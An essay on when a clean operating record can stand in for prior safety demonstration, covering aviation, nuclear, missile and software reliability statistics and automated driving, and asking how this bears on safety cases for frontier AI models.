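# Operating experience in place of prior safety demonstration: when it can count, and whether it can for frontier AI

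## Two ways to justify putting a hazardous system into use

Aircraft, nuclear reactors, rockets and chemical plants can kill many people when they fail. Before one of them goes into use, someone such as a regulator, a company's board or a military customer has to judge whether it is safe enough. Two kinds of evidence bear on that judgement. Prior demonstration is evidence gathered before use, by analysis, testing or proof, that a system is safe enough. Operating experience is the record of how much a system ran in real use, what failed, and what nearly failed.

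Assessors often need a catastrophe to be less likely than any test or analysis can establish in advance. If the system, or an earlier one much like it, has already run for some time without disaster, they have to decide how far that record can replace the missing demonstration. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a version of this decision. Buhl, Sett and colleagues wrote in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future models with more dangerous capabilities. A very large number of people have been using the earlier models for years.

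### Most industries use both

Commercial aviation depends heavily on both kinds of evidence. Engineers analyse a new airliner for failures that could put it in a dangerous state, and design against them. Once the aircraft is in service, crews report near misses and investigators examine accidents. Leveson (2020) recounts in *Safety III* that designers improved many of the oxygen systems, escape procedures and other safety provisions after accidents exposed flawed assumptions in the original designs.

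Nuclear power relies much more on prior demonstration. Measuring a reactor's safety by running it would take orders of magnitude longer than the pace of technical change allows, so regulators license a plant largely on an analysis of its barriers and shutdown systems. Leveson points out that the very low accident probabilities these analyses produce depend on the assumption that a disturbance in the process, a failure of the protection system and a failure of the physical barriers are statistically independent. Operators still collect experience and file event reports with the regulator, and for a long time the industry kept to a few designs, so a record could build up on them.

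Within a generation, the chemical industry shifted from learning mainly through experience towards analysing hazards in advance. Before the Second World War, plants were small and changed slowly enough for companies to learn from what went wrong and write the lessons into codes and standards. After the war, plants became larger and more complex, the worst possible accident became more severe, and trial and error became a poor way to learn. By the mid-1960s the industry had a formal method called the hazard and operability study, in which engineers go through a plant item by item and work out the causes and consequences of each deviation from normal running. They still draw on catalogues of how particular chemicals behave.

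### From fly-fix-fly to system safety

Fly-fix-fly, a phrase from aviation, is the practice of operating a system, repairing what fails and operating it again. According to *The History of System Safety*, a chapter in the textbook *System Safety for the 21st Century*, designers built an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, pilots flew it until problems appeared or it crashed, and the designers corrected the problems and sent it up again. The chapter dates this practice to before the 1940s and adds that it worked best with aircraft that flew low and slowly. Leveson places it very early in aviation, before the science of flight existed, when experiment was the only way to learn.

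Opposition to this approach dates from the post-war years, above all in military aviation. From 1952 to 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft in accidents that killed 8,547 people. The usual verdict was pilot error, but many aeronautical engineers in industry did not believe it. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) traces their objection to two 1946 papers by Amos Wood and William Stieglitz. Stieglitz wanted manufacturers to design safety into aircraft, as they did performance and structural strength, and to give a safety group the same standing as the group that calculates stresses.

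Experience with missiles settled the argument, at least for the military. Intercontinental missiles have no pilots, so accidents could not be blamed on pilot error, and the early liquid-fuelled ones blew up often. To save time, the Air Force built the missiles and their silos while it was still testing the missiles and training the crews, knowing that this would mean expensive changes later. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos during operational testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. The investigations found deficiencies so costly to correct that the Air Force retired the whole system after less than two years of service, instead of the planned ten or more, and brought forward its successor, Minuteman.

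According to Leveson, fly-fix-fly did reduce repeat accidents with identical causes, but the Department of Defense gave it up because it cost too much and because, for nuclear weapons, even one accident was unacceptable. The cost objection is a matter of degree, and it can grow stronger while safety improves. By the Air Force Safety Agency's figures, the accident rate fell from over 10 per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s to under 2 in the late 1980s, while annual losses rose from around $100 million towards $1 billion. The second objection rules out learning from accidents altogether, even if repairs are cheap.

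The replacement was called system safety. Its rule is to find hazards (states of the system that can lead to a loss) during design and eliminate or control them before the first accident. The Air Force wrote the approach into a specification for ballistic missiles in the early 1960s, and a standard for all the services, MIL-STD-882, followed in 1969. One of system safety's stated objectives is to use historical safety data from similar programmes, but analysis came first because technology was changing too fast for experience to accumulate.

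The best evidence that designing safety in beforehand works is itself operating experience. The Air Force Safety Agency compares two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. Through 1981 the F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 hours; the F-14, whose airframe did have one, had 5.77. The agency says this proves little, because the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractor and operating environment. Leveson has a stronger case in SUBSAFE, the programme that the US Navy set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, which concentrates on keeping a submarine watertight and able to recover from flooding. Before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost a submarine in peacetime about every two to three years. In the next 57 years it lost none that was in the programme; at the old rate it would have lost roughly 19 to 28. Other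 things changed in those decades too, but the gap is large.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that complying with fixed design rules did not make companies think through the safety of their own plants. Other critics say that a good safety case is so hard to write or review that the document gives false assurance. There is little empirical evidence either way.

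Operating data can be used in a safety case both before and after approval. Before approval, it can serve as evidence, for example that a pump of the same type has run for a given number of hours elsewhere without a dangerous failure. The developer must then explain why those hours are relevant to this plant. After approval, operating data can confirm or contradict the assumptions in the case, which in some industries the developer has to keep up to date for as long as the system runs. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case for a frontier AI model, with an objective of a kind familiar in engineering: the model should have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. As evidence, they list risk studies, expert consultation, tests of dangerous capabilities, reports from outsiders who attack the model, and forecasts of how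 much later improvements could add. A developer could gather all of this before release. The list does not include operating data, though a safety case of this form could.

### When a record can count

The value of an operating record as evidence of safety depends on whether it covers many independent exposures, whether people can see the precursors to failures, and whether they can survive the failures. It also depends on whether the system stays similar enough for its record to apply, and whether anyone fixes the problems found during operation.

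An exposure is one occasion, such as an hour, a flight, a mile or a session, on which the failure could have happened. A record needs many exposures, because a failure that occurs once in a million flights will almost certainly not appear in the first ten thousand. The exposures also have to be independent, meaning that the outcomes of some do not determine the outcomes of others. Otherwise a new exposure adds no evidence. If a thousand copies of a deterministic program receive the same input, they all succeed or all fail, so the thousand runs provide no more evidence than one run.

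People make the same mistake about safeguards. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), recall that the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather rested partly on trust in a backup seal. When the first seal failed, it led the second to fail too, so the two were never independent protections. A related problem is common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several units or safeguards at once. A long record without incident may mean only that the common cause has not yet occurred.

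Serious accidents are ideally rare, so an organisation that learns only from them learns seldom and only after great harm. Precursors, which are events that contain part of the sequence leading to a serious accident but stop short of it, are usually more frequent and show which safeguard is failing. Leveson calls near-miss reporting in aviation enormously successful for this reason. But someone has to recognise the event as a warning, and counting broken parts is not enough. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced a spurious signal that engineers regarded as normal. The software treated the signal as touchdown and cut the engines. As Leveson and colleagues stress, every component had worked as specified, so a log of component failures would have been empty until the crash. They use the case to distinguish reliability (parts doing what their specification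 requires) from safety (freedom from unacceptable losses). An excellent reliability record can give little information about safety.

Fly-fix-fly works only if failures are survivable, meaning that they leave people able to investigate, repair and continue. The Atlas F explosions were survivable in this sense for the Air Force, though barely for the programme. An accidental nuclear detonation might not have been. People disagree about how much anyone can learn from a catastrophe whose severity falls between these two.

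Similarity is a condition because an operating record describes a particular system used in a particular way. Engineers call the conditions and inputs a system meets in use its operational profile, and a change in that profile can make an old record irrelevant even if the machine stays the same. Leveson observes that airline accidents now tend to follow changes in design, operations or environment that have undermined the assumptions behind the original design. One remedy is to leave the system unchanged, but few companies in a competitive industry would accept the drawbacks. According to Leveson and colleagues, US air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years. This stability let controllers learn from experience and helped the accident rate, but it also brought the system close to gridlock.

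American railways show what happens without repair. Leveson reports that coupling and uncoupling cars killed 16,000 railroad workers and crippled 170,000 between 1888 and 1894. The railways had ample exposure and warning, and they survived every accident, but managers blamed careless workers. When *Scientific American* wrote about automatic couplers in 1896, they had been practical for about twenty years, but Congress had required railways to fit them only in 1893. The death rate had already fallen by 35 per cent. The accidents had led to no improvement until the railways were forced to act on them. Repair also reduces similarity, because each fix makes the system slightly different from the one that earned the record.

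### Three attitudes to a good record

One school holds that experience makes systems safe, because analysis covers only the failures that analysts think of and use finds the rest. *Rational Accidents*, by the sociologist John Downer, gives this view some support. It argues that even the most rigorous assessment of a complex technology can contain undetectable errors, and that the jetliner is the one such technology that nevertheless appears to reach near-perfect reliability. Leveson, who disagrees with this school, grants that experiment is the only way to learn when little science exists. But she adds that experiments should be left to test pilots and wind tunnels, and that it would be grossly irresponsible to base aviation safety on accident investigation.

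Leveson sympathizes with those who say that proof of safety must come first where failure would be catastrophic. *The History of System Safety* says that systems of this kind, such as nuclear weapons and spacecraft, had to be "first-time safe". The argument from consequences is hard to rebut, but it doesn't establish that the available proof is any good. Leveson concedes that researchers have run surprisingly few experiments on the accuracy of probabilistic risk assessment, and that the results were not encouraging. She recommends relying less on calculated probabilities and more on designs that remove the hazard. That is a good approach where engineers know what the hazards are and how to remove them, but it helps less where they don't.

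A third attitude is that experience should receive limited credit by rule. A regulator or customer writes down in advance what record counts, on which version of the system, in what conditions, and which part of the prior demonstration it may replace. Nobody then has to interpret an uneventful record under pressure to proceed. Investigators found that the causes of the Atlas launch failures included managers' decisions to keep to the schedule despite contrary indications. A written rule gives managers less discretion to do this. But assessing independence and similarity takes judgement, and a rule that counts only hours or flights because they are easy to count will give credit for records that do not justify it.

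## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

A rule that credits a clean record has to specify how long the record must be. A few thousand failure-free exposures can support a modest claim, such as fewer than one failure per thousand exposures. Supporting the claims that aviation authorities make about airliners can require more failure-free hours than a whole fleet will fly before it retires.

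### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same small probability *p* on every exposure, and that the exposures are independent. The chance of *n* exposures in a row without failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. After such a record, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value that would have given the record only a 5 per cent chance, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. Because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. For a 99 per cent bound, the 3 becomes 4.6.

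The 95 per cent figure means that if the true failure probability were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the system meets the claim, which depends partly on what the assessor believed before the test.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes a case in which the required amount of testing was feasible. In the early 1990s British regulators had to decide whether to license the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, whose main emergency protection system ran on software. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the reactor needs the system to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would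 be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could provide more of the protection, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 demands without a failure; for 99 per cent confidence, the paper gives 4,602. After the reactor was licensed, testers ran the software through many realistic demands, and the results supported the one-in-1,000 claim with high confidence.

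Engineers usually quote a target for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting a claim to meet that target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at the required rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of a single such failure in 30 years. They consider this requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems. But those figures imply that the fleet flies only about 100 million hours in its lifetime, so thirty such fleets would have to fly their whole lives without the failure to support the claim.

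### Starting from ignorance

A customer may care less about bounds than about how long a system will keep running after it passes its test. Littlewood and Strigini answer this question for an assessor with no prior opinion about the system.

Let λ be the number of failures per hour. A system with rate λ survives *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*). The assessor can represent ignorance of λ by giving every value equal weight. After *t*₀ hours without failure, each value's weight is multiplied by e^(−λ*t*₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have survived the test, so higher rates lose more of their weight. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over the remaining weights gives *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

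If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, and establishing a median life of a billion hours takes a billion failure-free hours. Being 95 per cent sure that the system will survive the next year would take 19 failure-free years. This agrees with the rule of three, because the same weights put a 95 per cent probability on a rate below 3/*t*₀. The result seems worse than that rule only because a system failing at a rate of 3/*t*₀ would on average fail after a third of the time it has already run.

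Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can dispute whether equal weights are the right way to represent ignorance, but such objections don't remove a gap of several orders of magnitude. An assessor who needs a median life of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins.

### More units, faster tests and repairs

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a computer that may fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, or once in ten billion hours on average. A laboratory running one unit until it failed would expect to wait 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 units at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give a very poor estimate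 of the failure rate. They add that fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that a project can rarely afford to test more than ten.

Testing faster than real time helps when a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer receives about ten inputs a second, which leaves no idle time to skip. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation, and the program that marks each answer right or wrong, can be trusted.

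Repairing faults during testing does not make the required time practical either. Reliability growth is the fall in failure rate as people find and remove faults, and statistical models can extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to an experimental program in which each repair cut the failure probability by a factor of about four. To reach the flight-computer requirement, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the five other programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The times are so long because testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining bugs rarely cause any. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

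Another idea is to have separate teams write two versions of a program so that each can catch the other's errors. Experiments found that a second version helps, but much less than it would if the two failed independently. Some inputs are hard, so when one version fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. If failures were independent, two versions that each failed once in 100,000 hours would fail together extremely rarely, and the pair would need little testing. Because they are not, developers have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as much operation as testing the pair as a single system.

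A system can be extremely reliable even if these limits prevent anyone from showing it in advance. Littlewood and Strigini mention the telephone switches of the US Bell system, which contained complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People knew the switches were this reliable from the records of very many copies in service.

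### Does a program have a failure rate?

Some engineers reject this arithmetic for software. They argue that a program doesn't wear out at an unpredictable time, as a physical component does. Its design faults are there from the first day, and it fails whenever the triggering circumstances recur exactly. On this view, software failures are systematic, and a program is either correct or incorrect. Bishop and colleagues remember software experts taking this position 30 years earlier. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that practitioners they respected still thought it infeasible to put probabilities on design faults, and saw the demand for such numbers as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Leveson's advice to rely less on calculated probabilities and more on removing hazards has similar practical implications.

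Butler and Finelli give the usual reply. They agree that software in itself is either correct or incorrect, but its inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order. If each input has a probability *p* of triggering a fault, and *K* inputs arrive per hour, the chance of failure within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*Kpt*), the same formula as for a component that fails at random. The uncertainty is about which inputs cause failure and when they will arrive.

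This seems right, but it means the failure rate depends on both the program and its operational profile. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert the rate for one environment into the rate for another. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) therefore requires testers to generate cases at random with the same probabilities as in actual use. Software also lacks the continuity that engineers rely on in other fields. A bridge that carries a heavy load will normally carry a lighter one, but a program can handle two similar inputs correctly and fail on one between them. If somebody deliberately searches for inputs that cause failure, the assumption that inputs arrive at random no longer holds.

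Littlewood and Strigini also reject using the infeasibility results to defend existing practice. Others argue that aviation was right to certify software without demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours, since nobody can demonstrate it. But deciding which development practices make accidents rarer is itself a question about probabilities, and there is little hard evidence on it. Littlewood and Strigini would prefer that an authority admit its confidence is limited, then either refuse deployment or openly accept a less stringent requirement for the first years of use.

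### What prior belief buys

Most assessors know something about the design, the developer and the tests, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with the operating record. The standard method requires a probability distribution over all possible failure rates before seeing the operating record, but experts find it hard to supply even one or two points on that distribution. Analysts tend to fill in the rest with a mathematically convenient form, and when the record contains no failures, that choice can determine the result.

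Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem. It combines a few stated prior beliefs with operating data and gives the least favourable conclusion consistent with both. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99 per cent confident that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005, and states no other beliefs. In the least favourable case, there is a 99 per cent chance that the failure probability is exactly 0.0005 and a 1 per cent chance that the system always fails. The probability that the next demand fails is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105, or about one in 95, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance that the system always fails.

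Now the system handles 50 demands without failure. A system that always fails could not have done this, so the assessor needs a new worst case. That is a system that fails about once in 50 demands, which is bad enough to matter but would still survive 50 demands a little more than a third of the time. Reweighting the two possibilities by how likely each was to produce the clean record gives a 0.000573 chance of failure on the next demand, or about one in 1,750. An assessor who started from ignorance would put that chance at one in 52 after the same 50 demands, so the prior belief lowers the estimate more than thirtyfold.

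Further clean operation brings the figure closer to 0.0005 but never below it, because the expert never expressed confidence in anything better. But if the expert gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults, enough clean operation will support any claim. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would be more comfortable with "they may have got this simple design completely right" than with a belief in a tiny but non-zero failure rate.

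The expert still has to justify the 99 per cent, and one source of evidence is the past success of the developer's methods. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its attempts and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), by a formula in Littlewood and Strigini. Eight successes in a row give 90 per cent, and it takes 98 in a row to reach 99 per cent. A success here means a product that achieved the required reliability, and hardly anyone has checked this for the most demanding requirements. The expert's prior confidence in a new system, which shortens the test it needs, therefore often depends on very long records of older systems.

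### How doubt limits confidence

Bishop and colleagues' worst-case failure probability before operation begins is *x* + *y* − *xy*, where *y* is the failure probability the expert believes in and *x* is the expert's doubt about it. The result can never be smaller than either *x* or *y*. An expert who believes in a failure probability of one in 10,000 must be 99.91 per cent confident in it to support even the weaker claim of one in 1,000. Failure-free operation reduces this doubt, but only if the operation is what the assessor believes it to be.

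Doubt about the test itself is harder to remove. Suppose an assessor sees a 5 per cent chance that the test conditions did not resemble real use, and can say nothing about safety in that case. If the failure-free record gives no evidence about whether the conditions were realistic, the confidence in safety that the assessor can guarantee stays below 95 per cent however long the test runs.

If an assessor doubts that outcomes are independent, more failure-free operation can eventually lower confidence in a system. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad calculate what happens when an assessor gives some probability to each outcome depending on the one before. Worst-case confidence first rises with failure-free operation, then falls towards zero. If outcomes are independent, even a good system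 should fail eventually, so an extremely long run without failure starts to suggest that conditions have stayed easy. A system worse than required could produce the same run in easy conditions. The fall comes later when the assessor is more certain of independence. Few assessors would hold exactly the beliefs that produce this worst case, but it does undermine the idea that more failure-free hours must always help.

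### Automated driving

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in a study for the RAND Corporation, asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) rework the study and report its figures in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The US death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by this rate gives the distance the vehicles would have to drive without a death, which is 275 million miles.

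Zhao and colleagues then add a prior belief. They imagine a developer who aims for a vehicle 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor who is 90 per cent confident before road testing that the vehicle meets this goal. In the worst case, a vehicle that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that misses it is only just worse than a human driver, so the failure is as hard as possible to detect. The assessor's odds start at nine to one and must reach 19 to one for 95 per cent confidence. Every 64 million miles without a death doubles the odds, so 69 million miles are enough. An assessor who is only 10 per cent confident starts at one to nine and needs 476 million miles. An assessor who starts at even odds needs 273 million, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure.

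A single death increases the amount of operation needed much more for the Bayesian assessor. In the table, the even-odds row and the whole one-death column were calculated with the same formulas.

| Basis of the claim that the vehicle is as safe as US drivers | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| No prior belief (Kalra and Paddock's method) | 275 million | 435 million |
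| 90 per cent prior confidence in the goal | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 50 per cent prior confidence | 273 million | 1.8 billion |
| 10 per cent prior confidence | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

The jump from 69 million to 1.6 billion miles also depends on Zhao and colleagues' assumption that a good vehicle may be almost perfect, with one death in a million billion miles. A death would be so unlikely with such a vehicle that it would be strong evidence of a bad one. If the assessor could rule out anything safer than the goal, about 500 million miles would be enough.

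Waymo, a US developer of driverless cars, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020, and more than 10 billion in simulation. Even if none of the road miles involved a death, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. That record would have raised the assessor's confidence from 90 per cent to 92 per cent. It is too small to support a claim that the cars match human drivers on deaths. Supporting that claim without relying on prior belief would take at least 275 million miles with no deaths, or 435 million with one.

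A fleet of automated vehicles can show that it causes fewer injuries long before it can show that it causes fewer deaths, because injury crashes are far more common. Suppose a type of crash is 100 times as frequent as deaths. Human drivers would have about 22 of these crashes in 20 million miles, and a fleet that had only ten over the same distance would already have shown an improvement at the 95 per cent level. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries takes separate evidence that the ratio of deaths to injuries is no worse for automated vehicles than for human drivers, since automated vehicles may fail in different ways.

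All these figures assume that the vehicle and its operating conditions stay the same, so miles from an earlier software version count only with further argument. The human figure must also come from comparable roads. Developers sometimes point to a fall in the number of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider this trend useful for planning but not suitable for supporting safety claims.

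### What the log leaves out

Operating records often show that a failure happened but not what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad examine how this affects a safety claim, using the example of a monitor in an automated vehicle that either allows a planned manoeuvre or overrides it. The monitor can fail by overriding a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. They compare assessors who know which kind of failure occurred each time with assessors who know only the total number of failures. Their numbers are illustrative rather than drawn from a real fleet.

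If there have been no failures, assessors need the same amount of failure-free operation whether or not they would know the type of a failure. After one failure, an assessor who knows only that something failed can regain 95 per cent confidence after a finite number of further successes, but one who knows the type may never regain it. This is because the prior belief that the monitor is good leaves open that a good monitor almost never fails in this particular way, so one such failure suggests that the monitor is bad. If the assessor has evidence that neither type of failure can be rarer than some small minimum, confidence can be regained, but this can take a thousand times more operation than it would if the type were unknown.

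The infinite case depends on an extreme prior, and evidence from similar systems will often rule it out. The smaller gap is more worrying in practice, because an assessor can apply a conservative method correctly to a coarse log and still reach a conclusion that is far too optimistic. When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the confidence for every possible split of the failures and use the lowest. This keeps the claim conservative, but with the weaker prior a single failure reduces the confidence to zero, whether or not the developer recorded its type. To raise it above zero, the assessor needs evidence of how rare each type of failure can be.

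## Crediting experience when the system is repaired and changed

Most systems fail now and then, and engineers repair them, so the operating record mixes failures from several slightly different versions. Counting every failure equally is too harsh on the current version, because engineers may have removed the causes of the early ones, but counting only the hours since the last repair discards most of the evidence.

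### Failure rates that fall with repair

Statistical models of reliability growth are meant to use the whole record. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), they began with Duane, who in 1964 studied test programmes for complex aircraft accessories. When he plotted total failures against total test time, both on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. Such a line represents a power law, *N*(*T*) = λ*T*^β, where *N*(*T*) is the expected number of failures in the first *T* hours, λ is a scaling constant, and β measures the growth. As testing continues, failures become less frequent if β is below 1, occur at a constant rate if it is 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1.

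Crow later turned this observation into a statistical model, which engineers call the Crow-AMSAA model because the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularized it. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, λβ*T*^(β−1), which equals β times the average rate so far.

Suppose a system fails 20 times in its first 1,000 hours and β is 0.6. It has averaged 50 hours between failures. Its current failure rate is 0.6 × 20/1,000, or 0.012 per hour, so the mean time between failures is now about 83 hours. The increase from 50 to 83 hours is the model's credit for repairs.

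Further credit accumulates slowly on the same curve. Raising the mean from 83 to 10,000 hours would be a 120-fold improvement. Because the mean grows in proportion to *T*^0.4, total running time would have to grow by a factor of 120^2.5, or about 158,000, to 158 million hours. Engineers would have to deal with about 26,000 failures along the way.

Real systems show similar diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system under test. Between its 40th and 130th failures, its total running time increased almost twelvefold, but its estimated mean time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. Total running time rose from 22 times the estimated mean to 70 times.

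### Why rare faults remain

Repair brings diminishing returns because it removes frequent faults first. A fault that causes *r* failures per hour has a probability of e^(−*rt*) of causing none in *t* hours, and engineers who work only from failures will not find it until it causes one. After ten years of running, a fault that causes one failure a year has about a one in 22,000 chance of still being hidden, while a fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years has a 99.8 per cent chance.

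Littlewood and Strigini's evidence that such rare faults are common comes from Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software. According to Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), Adams analysed customers' reports of design errors from 1975 to 1980, and a third of the reports concerned faults at least that rare. Customers could find these faults only because they were running many copies. With 5,000 copies in continuous use, a fault of this kind would cause about one failure a year across all of them.

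Ladkin writes of a third of the reports, whereas Littlewood and Strigini write of a third of the faults. Ladkin infers that statistical testing can find only the faults behind about two-thirds of failures. But if a third of the faults are this rare, they cause far less than a third of failures, because it takes 1,000 of them to cause as many failures as one fault that appears every five years. The data set is also tiny, as Derek Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?*, though it is one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software.

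Adams asked whether customers should install fixes before a fault affected them. He concluded that most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which customers found early. Once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, he thought the typical customer should usually wait until a fault caused trouble before installing its fix, partly because fixes can introduce new errors. This advice is sensible for ordinary computer problems but not for faults that could kill people, because a fault's frequency doesn't indicate how severe its consequences are.

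### A bound that depends on the number of faults

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate an upper bound on a program's future failure rate using only its running time *t* and its number of initial faults *N*, without extrapolating a curve. They assume that the conditions of use are stable, that engineers correctly remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that removing one fault does not affect the others.

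A fault with failure rate *r* has probability e^(−*rt*) of remaining after *t* hours, so on average it contributes *r*e^(−*rt*) to the program's failure rate. If *r* is large, engineers have almost certainly removed the fault, and if *r* is tiny, the fault contributes little even if it remains. The contribution is largest in between, at *r* = 1/*t*, where the derivative e^(−*rt*)(1 − *rt*) is zero. Its value there is 1/(e·*t*), where e is about 2.718. The expected failure rate of a program that started with *N* faults is therefore at most *N*/(e·*t*).

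For 100 faults and a million hours of running, the bound is about 3.7 failures per 100,000 hours, or one in about 27,000 hours. This is often too pessimistic, because the bound is exact only if all 100 faults have the same failure rate of one in a million hours. If the failure rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the bound would be about four times too high. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic bound for faults whose rates follow a bell curve on that scale. Even so, the original bound shows how little repair can do for the most demanding targets. With a single fault at the start, it takes 368 million hours, nearly four times the lifetime flying of a fleet of 1,000 airliners, to bring the bound down to one failure in a billion hours.

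The main difficulty is estimating *N*. Ladkin reports that good practice in 2005 left less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code, so 100 faults would be a cautious figure for a program of 100,000 lines. The best result he knew of, on a smart-card project of that size, was 0.04 per thousand lines, or four faults in total. But such counts include only the faults that someone has found.

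Bishop and Bloomfield compared their bound with several sets of failure data. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times to failure were longer than the bound required. One type of telephone switch sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound. But for the switches, they set *N* at one and a half times the number of faults already known. This is a fair test of the formula, but it doesn't show that a developer could have estimated *N* before the switches went into service.

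### Three forecasts from one record

For the system with 20 failures in 1,000 hours, the running time needed to reach a low failure rate depends heavily on the choice of model. If the system started with 100 faults, Bishop and Bloomfield's bound guarantees an expected failure rate of no more than one in 10,000 hours after 368,000 hours of running and repair. On the Crow-AMSAA curve, reaching that rate takes 158 million hours. The two differ so much because the curve is a power law, which implies an endless supply of ever rarer faults, whereas the bound assumes a fixed number at the start. If some failures have causes that engineers cannot remove, such as random breakdowns of parts, the system may never reach that rate.

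In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, finds signs of this third outcome. He examined 14 sets of failure times, most from military handbooks. Reliability improved in ten, with the final failure rate averaging 17 per cent of the initial one. In nine of those ten, the rate fell quickly at first, typically over about six failures, and then stayed roughly constant. In the other four sets, the rate rose to between two and five times its initial value.

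The size of these changes is uncertain because Jones takes each initial rate from the time of the first failure alone. A system with a constant failure rate has an 18 per cent chance of first failing within a fifth of its average interval between failures, and it would then appear to have improved at least fivefold. Chance probably doesn't explain all ten cases, but it may explain some. Still, the data suggest that an assessor should check whether growth has levelled off before giving credit for future growth.

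### What a change does to the old record

All these models assume that repairs succeed on average. Littlewood and Strigini consider this assumption unacceptable for a safety-critical system, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. To be as confident after a repair as just before the last failure, an assessor must be confident that the repair added no new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain that confidence except to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from the repair.

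In branches of engineering other than software, designers can often change one weak part, test the new part under stress and leave the rest alone. The old operating record then still applies to most of the system. Software engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, so it's harder to say how much of the record applies to a new version.

One way to credit earlier experience is to assume that the new version or setting is no worse than the old. Transport and medical regulators use versions of this principle, and AI developers rely on something like it when they cite the record of earlier models. Every failure-free hour of the old system counts as an hour of the new one if the assumption is certain, but the credit shrinks quickly if it is only probable.

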